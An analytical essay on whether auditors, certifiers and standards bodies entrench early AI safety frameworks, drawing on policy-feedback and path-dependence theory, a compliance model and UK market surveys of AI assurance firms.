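# Do auditors, certifiers and standards bodies lock in early AI safety frameworks?

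## The claim, the three templates and the people who check compliance

An AI safety framework sets out how an organisation should look for dangers in its AI systems and what it must do about the ones it finds. AI companies, standards committees and legislatures have written many of these frameworks in the past few years, and a trade has grown up around them. Consultants draft the policies, software firms sell tools for collecting evidence, specialist organisations test the models, and auditors issue certificates. This trade is usually called AI assurance, and it provides services and tools to measure, evaluate and communicate whether an AI system or its developer can be trusted. Governments encourage it. For example, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) promises £11 million for new assurance methods and a consortium to work towards an assurance profession.

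The frameworks are first attempts, as several of the people who wrote them admit. This raises the worry that people who now earn money or standing from one design may defend it even after someone finds a better one.

### The claim

The strongest version of the claim is that early AI safety frameworks get harder to redesign every year, even if everyone involved acts in good faith. Redesign here means changing what a framework requires or who checks it. On this account, somebody has to choose a design before anyone knows much about what works, and the design becomes a template when other companies, standards or laws copy it. Firms then hire people who know the template, write courses about it, build it into software and win official approval to check it. These people become a constituency, a group whose income, jobs or standing depend on a rule and which can act together to defend it. They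 understand the rule better than most legislators do and would lose something definite if it changed, while the gains from a better design would be spread thinly over a public that does not follow the subject.

The claim that auditors, certifiers and standards bodies lock in early AI safety frameworks draws on older ideas. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of early US hearings on AI oversight, quotes Langdon Winner's 1980 remark that choices about a new technology "become strongly fixed in material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". The claim concerns lock-in, which means that a particular choice has become difficult to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses path dependence, a term from the same tradition, to mean that past decisions constrain later ones.

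George Stigler is the usual authority on the motive for lock-in. He argued in 1971 that firms with concentrated stakes have more reason to influence rules than dispersed consumers do. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites him, and separately warns that prescriptive mandates for emerging technologies can fix early assumptions in law. But Stigler wrote about regulated firms, and applying his argument to the people who check those firms takes a further step. Political scientists have tried to supply that step with policy feedback theory, the study of how policies create their own supporters.

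A rule can also persist when nobody defends it. The UK government's roadmap says this could happen if the methods that assurance firms use are certified, because a certificate is static and a firm that holds one finds it harder to update its methods as practice improves. It adds that the certificate may suggest a consensus that does not exist. A simple procedure for updating certificates might solve this problem, which is separate from that of a constituency that fights updates.

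The opposite expectation existed from the start. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay defending the voluntary frameworks, predicted that the frameworks would make effective regulation easier, because they provide information about existing practice and a way to improve policy step by step. Both expectations begin with early adoption, but they differ on whether it produces lessons faster than it produces people with a stake in ignoring them.

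### Three templates

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. The developer sets a capability threshold, evaluates its models against it, adds safeguards if a model reaches it, and reports the results. For example, if a model could meaningfully help people of modest resources and expertise with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic must run protections that include classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it switched these protections on in May 2025 and will now publish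 a Risk Report every three to six months.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in a similar way. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its model Astra became the first to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation triggered a demand for stronger safeguards.

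The contents of this template have changed repeatedly. Anthropic's version history lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Version 3.0 removed the implied promise to pause development if safeguards fell short, and Anthropic conceded that pre-set capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists periodic updating among the features that the policies share.

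The threshold-and-safeguard pattern has lasted better than the specific contents of the frameworks that use it. An early critique, *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, argued that developers should instead build on the risk management practised in other industries. Three years later, developers still use the pattern. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common industry standards under which a company would have to show adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If anything is locking in, it is this pattern, and it may have lasted simply because it is a good one.

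An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI, as specified in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard applies to a bank that uses a chatbot as well as to the company that built the chatbot. It requires the organisation to assess, at planned intervals, how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. It sets no capability level at which a developer must stop or add protections. A certificate shows that the organisation runs its procedures, but does not show that any given model is safe.

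The EU AI Act treats certain AI systems as products, much as older EU law treats lifts or toys. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software for screening job applicants, the provider must put it through conformity assessment, a check that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. One requirement is that the system can automatically log events while it runs. Technical detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, from data quality and human oversight to conformity assessment itself. Once the Official Journal of the EU cites a harmonised standard, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, and the Commission's guidance explains that public authorities must then prove otherwise. This legal advantage gives interested parties a reason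 to try to influence the standard's wording.

### Who pays whom

Larkfield, an imaginary company, sells software that ranks job applicants. A bank is interested but first asks to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Larkfield buys the text of the standard from a national standards body. Experts wrote it in committee, and their employers paid for most of their time. Public money also helps. The Commission says it gives the European standards bodies grants for their AI work, and that one programme, StandICT.eu, has channelled over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts across information technology.

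Nobody at Larkfield has done this before, so the company pays a consultant to compare its practices with the standard and draft whatever is missing. It subscribes to governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software, which turns rules into controls, evidence requests and reports. It may also send someone on a course, perhaps for the AI governance certificate from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

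Larkfield then hires and pays a certification body, a firm that audits organisations against a standard and issues certificates. The auditor who visits works for that firm. The certification body pays an accreditation body, which checks and approves such firms. Britain's accreditation body is UKAS, which was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 when the government published its roadmap in September 2025.

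| Step | What it supplies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard writer | The text | Experts' employers, public grants, buyers of the standard |
| Consultant | Advice and draft policies | Larkfield |
| Software vendor | Controls and evidence tracking | Larkfield |
| Certification body and its auditor | Audit and certificate | Larkfield |
| Accreditation body | Approval of the certification body | The certification body |

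Nearly all the money starts with Larkfield, and Larkfield spends it because the bank asked. These businesses therefore all benefit if customers keep asking. They differ more in what they want the standard to require. A consultant might welcome a new edition, since every client then needs advice again. Some organisations work at more than one step. For example, BSI, the British national standards body, also sells certification and an algorithm-auditing service.

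A familiar weakness of this arrangement is that the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes the conflict of interest when a reviewer also sells the company other services, but adds that auditors have a reputation to protect. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, is less reassured. Established audit and law firms bring reputations from older work, but specialist newcomers have little reputation to lose, and she sees a rational incentive for them to issue overly positive certificates. Lenient checking bears on lock-in only indirectly, because lenient auditors may want quite different things from the rules than auditors who resist changing them.

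The chain changes with a different template. For hiring software, the EU Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the consultant and the software vendor still get paid, but the provider doesn't have to hire an outside certifier. In other cases, including many medical devices that contain AI, the provider must hire a notified body, a firm that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments required by EU law. Langenbucher finds that mandatory audits are rare in AI-specific laws, but she expects market pressure to bring in outside checkers anyway.

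Frontier frameworks have hardly any such chain. The developer runs most of the tests and picks any outside reviewers, and no body accredits those reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating one, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. It also calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Staff of METR, the evaluation company Apollo Research and the product-testing firm UL Solutions helped write it. They know the work, but some of their employers could gain from a regime that required more of it.

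### From voluntary policy to law

The frontier template's designers wanted legislators to copy it. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create a "testbed" for practices that could feed into regulation. The UK government supported the idea early. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* put "responsible capability scaling" first among nine recommended processes, while cautioning that practice was still evolving. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven companies that followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, and describes these frameworks as a foundation for the laws that came next.

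The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety and security framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement.

These laws mainly copied the duty to have a framework. Anthropic's behaviour suggests that this leaves developers considerable room. It completely rewrote its voluntary policy after SB 53 had become law, and it keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. A developer can still redesign its thresholds fairly easily, but replacing developer-written frameworks altogether would now require several legislatures to act.

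### Four tests

The claim links several separate assertions, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others. The following sections therefore apply the same four questions to each body of evidence.

1. Does the group exist? There must be people whose income or standing depends on the rule, and some means for them to act together, such as a trade association or seats on a committee. A count of firms that advertise AI services does not establish this.

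2. Is its investment template-specific? Template-specific investment is money or training spent on one framework that loses value if the framework changes. Skill at interviewing staff and keeping records survives almost any redesign, whereas approval to certify against one particular standard may not. A dispute in the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's post turns on exactly this. One commenter guessed that around 60% of talent and funding in AI safety had gone into plans built on if-then commitments, with METR and Apollo as central pillars; another replied that both organisations had substantially changed course at least a year earlier. Both are insiders' impressions, but if the reply is right, even evaluators founded around one template could move.

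3. Does it act politically? Relevant acts include lobbying, responding to consultations and drafting standards, and they have to concern redesign. A certifier who opposes the delay of a deadline wants the work sooner, which reveals little about whether it would resist a better test.

4. Does its action change outcomes? A final law that matches a lobby's request is weak evidence, because ministers or much larger industries may have wanted the same thing.

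Resistance to change does not by itself pass any of these tests. Karnofsky complains that people treated Anthropic's first policy as a "sacred cow", and the objections to version 3.0 were fierce. But the critics in those comments mostly objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. They defended the old design but did not claim to earn money from checking compliance with it.

Findings about one template also do not automatically apply to another. The Commission says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it has requested a separate standard. Larkfield's certificate therefore would not settle its EU obligations, and an ISO auditor's income does not measure anyone's stake in the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 differs even more from frontier developers' safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares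 such frameworks with international standards and notes that the standards often remain abstract, were not designed with frontier AI in mind and update too slowly for it. It recommends combining the two in future standards. If standards bodies do that, certifiers, who now have no stake in capability thresholds, could acquire one. Until then, anyone who applies findings about one template to another has to show a connection, such as the same firms selling both kinds of check or the same requirement appearing in both texts.

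## Why a compliance industry might defend a rule, and when it would not

A firm that earns its living from a rule may want to protect any of three things. The first is the rule's text, meaning the particular requirements that its staff have learned and its software encodes. The second is the mandate, meaning the law or customer demand that makes anyone comply. The third is the firm's own role as the checker.

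People who worry about lock-in tend to treat a firm's interests in a rule's text, its mandate and the business it creates as one, although these interests can lead the firm to react quite differently to the same redesign. Suppose that the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 issues a much stricter edition. The body that certified Larkfield, the imaginary maker of hiring software, must retrain its auditors, but it still issues certificates because customers still ask for them. Now suppose that a government keeps every requirement but replaces private certifiers with its own inspectors. The text and the mandate survive, but the certification body loses the business. It would probably fight this change much harder than the new edition. A firm that cares only about the mandate might support a redesign, since the mandate could be abolished if the framework were discredited.

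### How rules acquire supporters

E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a 1935 book on American tariffs that "new policies create a new politics". For decades, political scientists mostly treated policies as the result of political struggles and rarely as a cause of them. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed the later work that took up Schattschneider's idea. In the version relevant here, a policy gives some people a benefit, and so a reason to organise to keep or enlarge it. The policy may also give them the means to do so, such as money, members or access to officials. After legislators made American Civil War pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand further improvements. In Sweden, unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union.

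AI auditors would gain paid work from a rule, and their most useful resource for defending it would probably be expertise. Pierson notes that governments often come to depend on information and skilled people that private groups control, which helps those groups turn their preferences into policy. A regulator with few staff who can evaluate an AI model has to ask people who do it for a living. If this is right, auditors and standards experts could influence technical details long before they have much money to spend on lobbying.

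His example of AARP, the American lobby for older people, is closer to a compliance industry, but it only partly supports the lock-in claim. AARP attracted members by selling health insurance. After the government created Medicare, its health insurance programme for the elderly, AARP sold policies that filled the gaps in Medicare's coverage, and those gaps helped to sustain a formidable lobby. But AARP had also done well before Medicare, and it adapted by selling a different product, as AI consultants could if the rules changed.

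Supporters still have to organise, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why many groups with a common interest never do. Every certification body gains from a law that requires certificates, whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying, so each would rather let the others pay. Small groups whose members each have a large stake overcome this problem more easily than large, scattered ones, and so do groups that can reserve some benefit for paying members, as AARP did with insurance. On Olson's account, a handful of big certifiers or a professional association that sells training might well organise to defend a rule, but thousands of freelance consultants probably wouldn't.

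Olson's argument also gives a reason to doubt the lock-in claim. Frontier AI developers are few and rich, and each has a great deal at stake, so if they want a cheaper or simpler rule, his theory does not predict that the auditors would win. New rules can also create this kind of opposition. Pierson recounts that American regulation in the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which led executives to form or revive organisations such as the Business Roundtable to defend business in general. He acknowledged that although these examples showed that policies can create supporters or opponents, nobody knew how often this happened.

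### Why switching gets expensive

A rule can also become hard to change without anyone lobbying for it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, borrows the explanation from economists who studied technology. In one example, an urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The mix of colours eventually settles at a level nobody can predict, and the first few draws influence it far more than the later ones. Pierson reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely, because the benefits of staying on the path grow relative to the alternatives.

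The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that produce these increasing returns, and ISO/IEC 42001 plausibly meets all of them to some degree. Set-up costs are high, since a certification body must train auditors and win accreditation before it can issue an accredited certificate. People learn by doing, so the tenth audit should take less effort than the first. Adopters gain from coordination, because Larkfield's certificate is worth more if every bank recognises it. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling, because a company choosing between standards will want the one it expects others to choose. Paul David's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which became the industry standard and remained so even though, by his account, more efficient layouts soon appeared.

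Pierson argues that institutions encourage people to invest in specialised skills and relationships, which makes those institutions harder to leave. He distinguishes these investments from sunk costs, which are past outlays that nobody can recover and that should not affect a choice made today. The fee an auditor paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 course is a sunk cost. But the training still helps the auditor earn money under the present standard, and a different standard would require another course. An auditor's reason to resist a redesign therefore depends on how much future income it would remove and how much retraining would cost.

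Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that this sort of lock-in is either unimportant or rare. They argued that it makes little sense to call an outcome inefficient if nobody could have known at the time that another option was better. If somebody could have known, they could usually have made money by backing the better option, using patents and investors to get through the early years. On this view, a start-up with a better way to test hiring software should be able to sell it to the bank, whatever certificate Larkfield holds. Critics have also disputed whether the better technology lost in many of the best-known cases.

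Pierson replies that nobody can patent a political institution or collect the profits from a better one. Politics has no prices to reveal mistakes and few competitors ready to replace a failing institution. Politicians also have short time horizons, and most decision rules favour the status quo. The argument seems right for the EU AI Act, since no start-up can displace a legal requirement by offering a better one. It is less convincing for ISO/IEC 42001, because customers could stop asking for it, although each might wait for the others to stop first.

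The age of an arrangement also affects how hard it is to replace. Pierson's 1993 article compares Ronald Reagan's pension policy with Margaret Thatcher's. American workers were already paying for the previous generation's pensions, so a move to private saving would have made them pay for their own as well. Britain's earnings-related scheme was less mature, and Thatcher managed a major shift to private provision. The AI templates are only a few years old, which probably puts them closer to the British case. Their defenders may also have had less time to organise.

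Lock-in of this kind is hard to observe because it takes alternatives off the agenda, so researchers who look for a fight may find none. Pierson thinks they probably need a comparable case without lock-in to detect it. An AI safety standard could therefore be hard to change even if certifiers say nothing in its defense. However, a standard's survival does not prove that it is locked in. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) observes that the concept has grown to cover almost any process in which someone can find or claim evidence of increasing returns.

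### Who gets to check

In *The System of Professions* (1988), a book about work more than rules, Andrew Abbott argues that professions compete for jurisdiction, a recognised claim to handle a certain kind of problem. When a new problem appears, several occupations define it in terms that suit their own expertise and press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. One may win full control while another accepts an advisory or subordinate role. This settlement lasts until a new technology or a stronger rival upsets it.

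AI safety looks like a problem of this sort. A certification auditor can treat it as a question of whether an organisation follows its procedures, a lawyer as a question of liability, and a machine-learning researcher as a question of what a model can do. The wording of a framework therefore affects who does the checking. An auditor with experience of other management systems can check whether Larkfield has documented its procedures. If the standard required a check on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the same auditor would need help or have to be replaced.

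Abbott's theory gives reason to expect strong resistance when a redesign moves work from one profession to another, and much less when the work stays where it is. But the profession that would gain the work has good reason to support the change, which makes it hard to treat the compliance industry as a single lobby.

Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal (2017) describe regulation as a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target, the company that must obey. The regulator enlists the intermediary, perhaps a certifier or a standards body, because it has expertise, capacity or legitimacy that the regulator lacks. The intermediary then interprets the rule, monitors the target and passes information back. It can pursue the regulator's goals, its own or the target's. A standards body that writes technical detail under the EU AI Act could therefore preserve an outdated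 approach, or improve on it, without a vote in parliament.

Whether an auditor or certifier defends a rule depends largely on whom it has to please. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, count AI assurance providers among the private regulators that compete to sell their services to the companies they regulate. A certifier therefore has a commercial reason to defend requirements its client finds comfortable, but could lose the client by defending ones the client finds pointless. An auditor that seems attached to a rule may really be reflecting its client's preference.

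### How rules lose their supporters

Policies can also weaken their own support. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that this self-undermining feedback is probably very common, despite the attention researchers had given to policies that entrench themselves. They later described several ways this can happen. An organised group may suffer losses it did not foresee when it accepted the policy. Politicians may respond to voters who resent losses more than they value gains. Or people may discover more alternatives, so a policy that once looked unavoidable no longer does.

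All of this could happen to AI safety frameworks. Certifiers might find the work pays less than they expected. A certified system might cause a scandal, after which politicians would rather attack the certificate than defend it. New alternatives seem especially likely because evaluation methods are still immature. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a mild example.

Coalitions can also split. Farmers, biofuel manufacturers and environmental groups all backed the EU's biofuels policy in its early years. The political scientist Grace Skogstad has traced how part of that coalition turned against the policy once its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and how the EU cut back its support without abolishing it. Support for an AI framework may be similarly mixed, with safety researchers backing it because they think it works and software vendors backing it because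 they sell tools for it. If the researchers lose confidence, the vendors might have to defend it alone.

In other cases a constituency never forms. Galvin (2020) stresses that policies do not automatically create the conditions that make them hard to reverse. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, which tracked a panel of Americans' responses to the Affordable Care Act, found that partisanship and distrust of government could offset the support that a policy would otherwise earn. It also argues that burdens produce political effects just as benefits do. The panel was made up of citizens, not firms, but the point about burdens applies to Larkfield, which mostly experiences ISO/IEC 42001 as an expense.

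A program with a strong constituency may still fail to expand. Lyndon Johnson was confident that older Americans would mobilise to protect their new health benefits, and Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare a tremendous political success. But it did not lead to coverage for other groups, although some of its sponsors had hoped it would.

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik studies six areas of American policy, including airline deregulation, farm subsidies and emissions trading, to explain why some celebrated reforms last while others erode. He concludes that a reform lasts when it destroys the existing policy subsystem, roughly the settled network of officials and interest groups around an issue, and reorganises politics around the new arrangement. Kelman's (2008) review, *How to sustain reforms*, explains that the book concerns reforms made on behalf of the general public, which lack the support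 of powerful groups and often face their opposition. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that his main lesson is that the political battle does not end when laws are enacted.

An AI safety framework is plausibly a reform of this kind. Its benefits would go to the public, and the companies it burdens may have reason to weaken it. If Patashnik is right, a framework in which nobody has invested will probably erode, and the compliance industry that worries critics may also be what preserves it. A better framework would also need supporters, and would have to break up the old arrangement to get them. It is therefore hard to say that a constituency is simply bad for safety, because if the existing framework is better than nothing but worse than an available alternative, the same group could prevent both its repeal and its improvement.

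### Locked-in customers and weak audits

"Lock-in" can also mean that a customer finds it costly to leave a supplier. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses this sense in a mathematical model of why harm can persist alongside thorough safety paperwork. Larkfield can stand in for the AI vendor in the model, and the bank for the vendor's customer.

Larkfield moves first, choosing how open its system will be to inspection and how much to do to prevent harm. The bank buys only if the openness reaches a fixed minimum, such as a certification requirement, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. Closer monitoring is more likely to uncover evidence of harm, which exposes Larkfield to penalties and lets the bank recover some of its losses. But a bank that cannot easily leave has less use for such evidence. In the model, its recourse shrinks to 1/(1 +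 s) of what it would otherwise be, where s is the cost of switching supplier. The bank therefore monitors less, so Larkfield faces a smaller risk of penalties and does less to prevent harm. Larkfield still meets the minimum for openness but has no reason to exceed it. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance: the vendor satisfies the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

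In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if Larkfield does nothing. Larkfield chooses to reduce it by

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ

up to a maximum of 0.6. Here 0.2 is the minimum openness, m is the bank's monitoring and Δ is the extra exposure to penalties that independent audits create. The bank's monitoring in turn depends on the switching cost and on how much harm remains. Solving for both gives these results:

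| Setting | Switching cost (s) | Audit exposure (Δ) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching ("portability") only | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The audit alone would have been enough, so the last row does not show that the two reforms depend on each other. Burnat and Davidson calculate in an appendix that audit exposure above about 0.42 eliminates harm at any switching cost. The minimum openness already leads Larkfield to reduce the probability by 0.18 even if the bank never monitors, and audits need only produce the rest of the reduction. Burnat and Davidson present the numbers as an illustration and did not calibrate them to real markets, so the fall from 0.37 to 0.27 is not an estimate of what portability would achieve.

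They also warn that auditing can become proxy compliance, because auditors and their clients may share an interest in appearing rigorous. A ceremonial audit adds little to Δ. The favourable result therefore depends on auditors who have real independence and access, and on a regulator who acts on what they find.

Burnat and Davidson's model bears directly on the quality of audits, but at most indirectly on political resistance to redesign. Its lock-in is between an AI vendor and a customer. The auditor is not a player, nobody lobbies, and the minimum requirement comes from outside the model. The indirect connection is their prediction that visible compliance can stay the same while outcomes get worse. If so, a failing template might still look adequate, and people who want to replace it would lack evidence. That would help any constituency defending the template, but it would also slow redesign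 if there were no such constituency.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from how the industry responds to proposals that change the rule's text, the mandate or the industry's role without changing the other two. For example, a certifier that opposes government inspectors is defending its role, but it has not shown that it wants to keep the present requirements.

| What a group may defend | Would support the lock-in claim | Would count against it |
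|---|---|---|
| Text | It opposes a requirement with better evidence behind it because its training, tools or approvals would lose value | It proposes or welcomes new requirements and retrains for them |
| Mandate | It opposes a replacement that would serve the same purpose with fewer paid checks | It accepts such a replacement, or defends the duty to comply while supporting new content |
| Role | It blocks public inspectors or a rival profession that could check better | It accepts competition, or gives up the work without a fight |

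How opposition varies between firms would matter as much as whether it exists. If firms resist a change because they have invested in a particular template, those that invested heavily should resist more than similar firms that invested little, unless they earn more from helping clients through the change than they lose from it.

Frontier safety frameworks have few outside checkers and have changed often, which fits the lock-in claim, but they may change often because their developers can rewrite them without anyone's permission. Comparing the templates with each other therefore will not settle whether outside checkers make rules harder to change. A better test would compare two requirements in the same law or standard, only one of which creates work for outside firms, to see which one legislators or committees find easier to change.

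## Market surveys: the size and structure of the AI assurance industry, 2023 to 2026

The most detailed official count of AI assurance firms seems to be in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The report found that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and employed 12,572 people. That is roughly one job for every seven in the UK's AI sector, which had 86,139 jobs according to the government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, although the two counts use different definitions.

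DSIT estimated that the 524 firms contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what a business produces minus the goods and services it buys from others. Suppose the consultant who advised Larkfield, the imaginary maker of hiring software, bills £100,000 in a year and spends £30,000 on software, travel and subcontractors. She adds £70,000 of value, which covers her pay and profit. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, gives the £1 billion as revenue, but the firms' revenue must have been higher.

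### How solid the numbers are

DSIT commissioned the estimates from Frontier Economics, a consultancy. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists a fee of £159,725 for AI assurance research between November 2023 and March 2024. Frontier estimated the size of the market and interviewed people in it.

These firms are hard to count because AI has no official industry code, so nobody can look them up in the national statistics. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex* describes how researchers for the separate survey of the AI sector used language models to search websites, news and official sources for firms that fitted an agreed definition, then added company records. Frontier Economics had earlier done something similar for data assurance, the business of giving people confidence in data and in how organisations handle it.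 For *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*, Frontier and a partner, glass.ai, searched more than 2 million businesses' descriptions of their services.

Estimates of the market's size depend heavily on how researchers define it. An earlier UK government report found 890 data assurance firms with 30,000 staff, more than twice the workforce that Frontier later found in AI assurance. A firm that checks training data could reasonably belong in either count. DSIT's ranges are also wide. It estimates that between 47% and 69% of AI assurance suppliers are in London, so the count of 524 suppliers is best read as "several hundred".

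The foreword to the UK government's 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 firms, but the introduction refers to 161 "UK-based" assurance firms and attributes that number to the same 2024 analysis. The government doesn't explain the difference. The wording suggests that 161 firms are based in Britain and the other 363 are foreign firms that sell there, but this is a guess. If it is right, the domestic firms that might lobby a British minister make up less than a third of the 524.

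Growth since 2023 is uncertain for similar reasons. DSIT counted 84 specialist AI assurance companies, compared with 17 in a 2023 government study, and concluded that this part of the market had grown significantly. It probably had, but the two counts come from different studies, and a study that looks specifically for assurance firms will tend to find more of them.

Forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of nearly three. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts £6.53 billion, assuming that the market keeps growing at the rate of the previous five years and many obstacles remain. The government's roadmap forecasts £18.8 billion if barriers to the wider use of AI come down. From a base of £1.01 billion, the lower figure requires growth of about 18% a year for eleven years and the higher one about 30%. People who promote the industry sometimes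 confuse the two forecasts. In BCS's June 2026 announcement, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the trade association techUK refers to six-fold growth if market barriers fall, but Frontier expected roughly that much growth even if many of them remained.

Both forecasts treat AI assurance as what DSIT calls a derivative product, meaning that companies that use more AI will probably buy more checks on it. Assurance firms therefore have a strong interest in the spread of AI, as their clients do, but much less reason to care which framework those clients follow.

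Comparable figures for other countries are scarce. DSIT concluded that the UK's market is larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France, but its main report gives no amounts for those three countries and no total for the EU. The comparison does imply rough upper limits. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so the US market should be worth less than about £8 billion. Similarly, Germany's should be worth less than about £1.3 billion and France's less than about £0.9 billion. American assurance firms could therefore form a much larger group than British ones, even though Britain's market is larger relative to its economy.

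### Who does the work

DSIT sorts the 524 firms by their main business:

| Type of firm | Number | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialist AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

AI developers are the largest group of suppliers and also major customers. Diversified firms presumably include the large accounting and consulting firms, which sell assurance alongside other services. Software vendors have no row of their own because DSIT classifies products separately from types of firm. Some suppliers sell advice, training and procedures, while others sell technical tools for testing AI systems. The count excludes non-profit organisations and universities, so it would leave out METR, a non-profit evaluator of frontier models, even if METR worked in Britain.

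The government gives no figure for independent third parties and describes them only as a "relatively small portion" of the market. The 84 specialists are the nearest approximation. They make up 16% of the firms and contribute £0.36 billion, or about 36% of the GVA. Most are small or very small businesses. The approximation is rough because a specialist may sell software instead of independent checks, and a diversified firm can audit another company's model.

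This matters for the lock-in claim because most of the headline group has mixed interests. Larkfield would count as an AI developer in DSIT's table if it began selling its bias-testing tool to other companies. It would then benefit from a rule that required bias tests. But Larkfield would also have to pass those tests, and its hiring software brings in far more money than the testing tool, so it would probably prefer a rule that was cheaper to comply with.

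The figures for the large professional firms are odd. DSIT found that specialists and AI developers together employ 96% of the AI assurance workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, an average of two or three each. The big accounting firms' teams may have been that small in early 2024, or the method may have missed people who spend only part of their time auditing AI.

Large accounting firms do some of this work. A speaker's biography in techUK's *One year on* (2026) describes a job at PwC validating and testing AI for financial services, on a team that developed methods for the firm's AI and modelling services. The speaker then moved to Holistic AI, which sells tools for adopting AI responsibly. Testing skills were useful to two quite different employers in this case, though one career proves little. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, also sees a fit between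 accountancy and AI assurance. In its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, its head of tech policy, Esther Mallowah, welcomes the government's attention to independence, competence and ethics, which she says matches the principles in ICAEW's code.

A large accounting firm can lobby effectively, but it can also move its staff to other work if an AI framework disappears. A five-person company with one product has far more to lose and can barely lobby. Unless somebody organises the small companies, the firms best able to defend a framework may therefore be the ones that need it least.

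### The government as organiser

The British government has started to do that organising. In June 2026 DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial term of one year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other founding members include BSI, the accreditation body UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies AI and society. Mancur Olson would have expected hundreds of scattered firms to struggle to form such a body, but here the state has taken on part of the burden.

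BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what the consortium should produce in its first year. The consortium will define the skills that AI assurance requires and write a voluntary code of ethics. It will also map the information that assurance providers need from their clients, recommend data standards that work across borders, and plan the route to a formally recognised profession. BCS says practitioners will need a way to show that they follow the code, likely a professional register.

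BCS has an interest in this outcome because it would gain standing, and perhaps fees, if it ended up running the register. It had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and it says its recommendations "feature throughout" the government's roadmap. Its ambitions also extend beyond auditors. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, called in September for the whole AI industry to professionalise.

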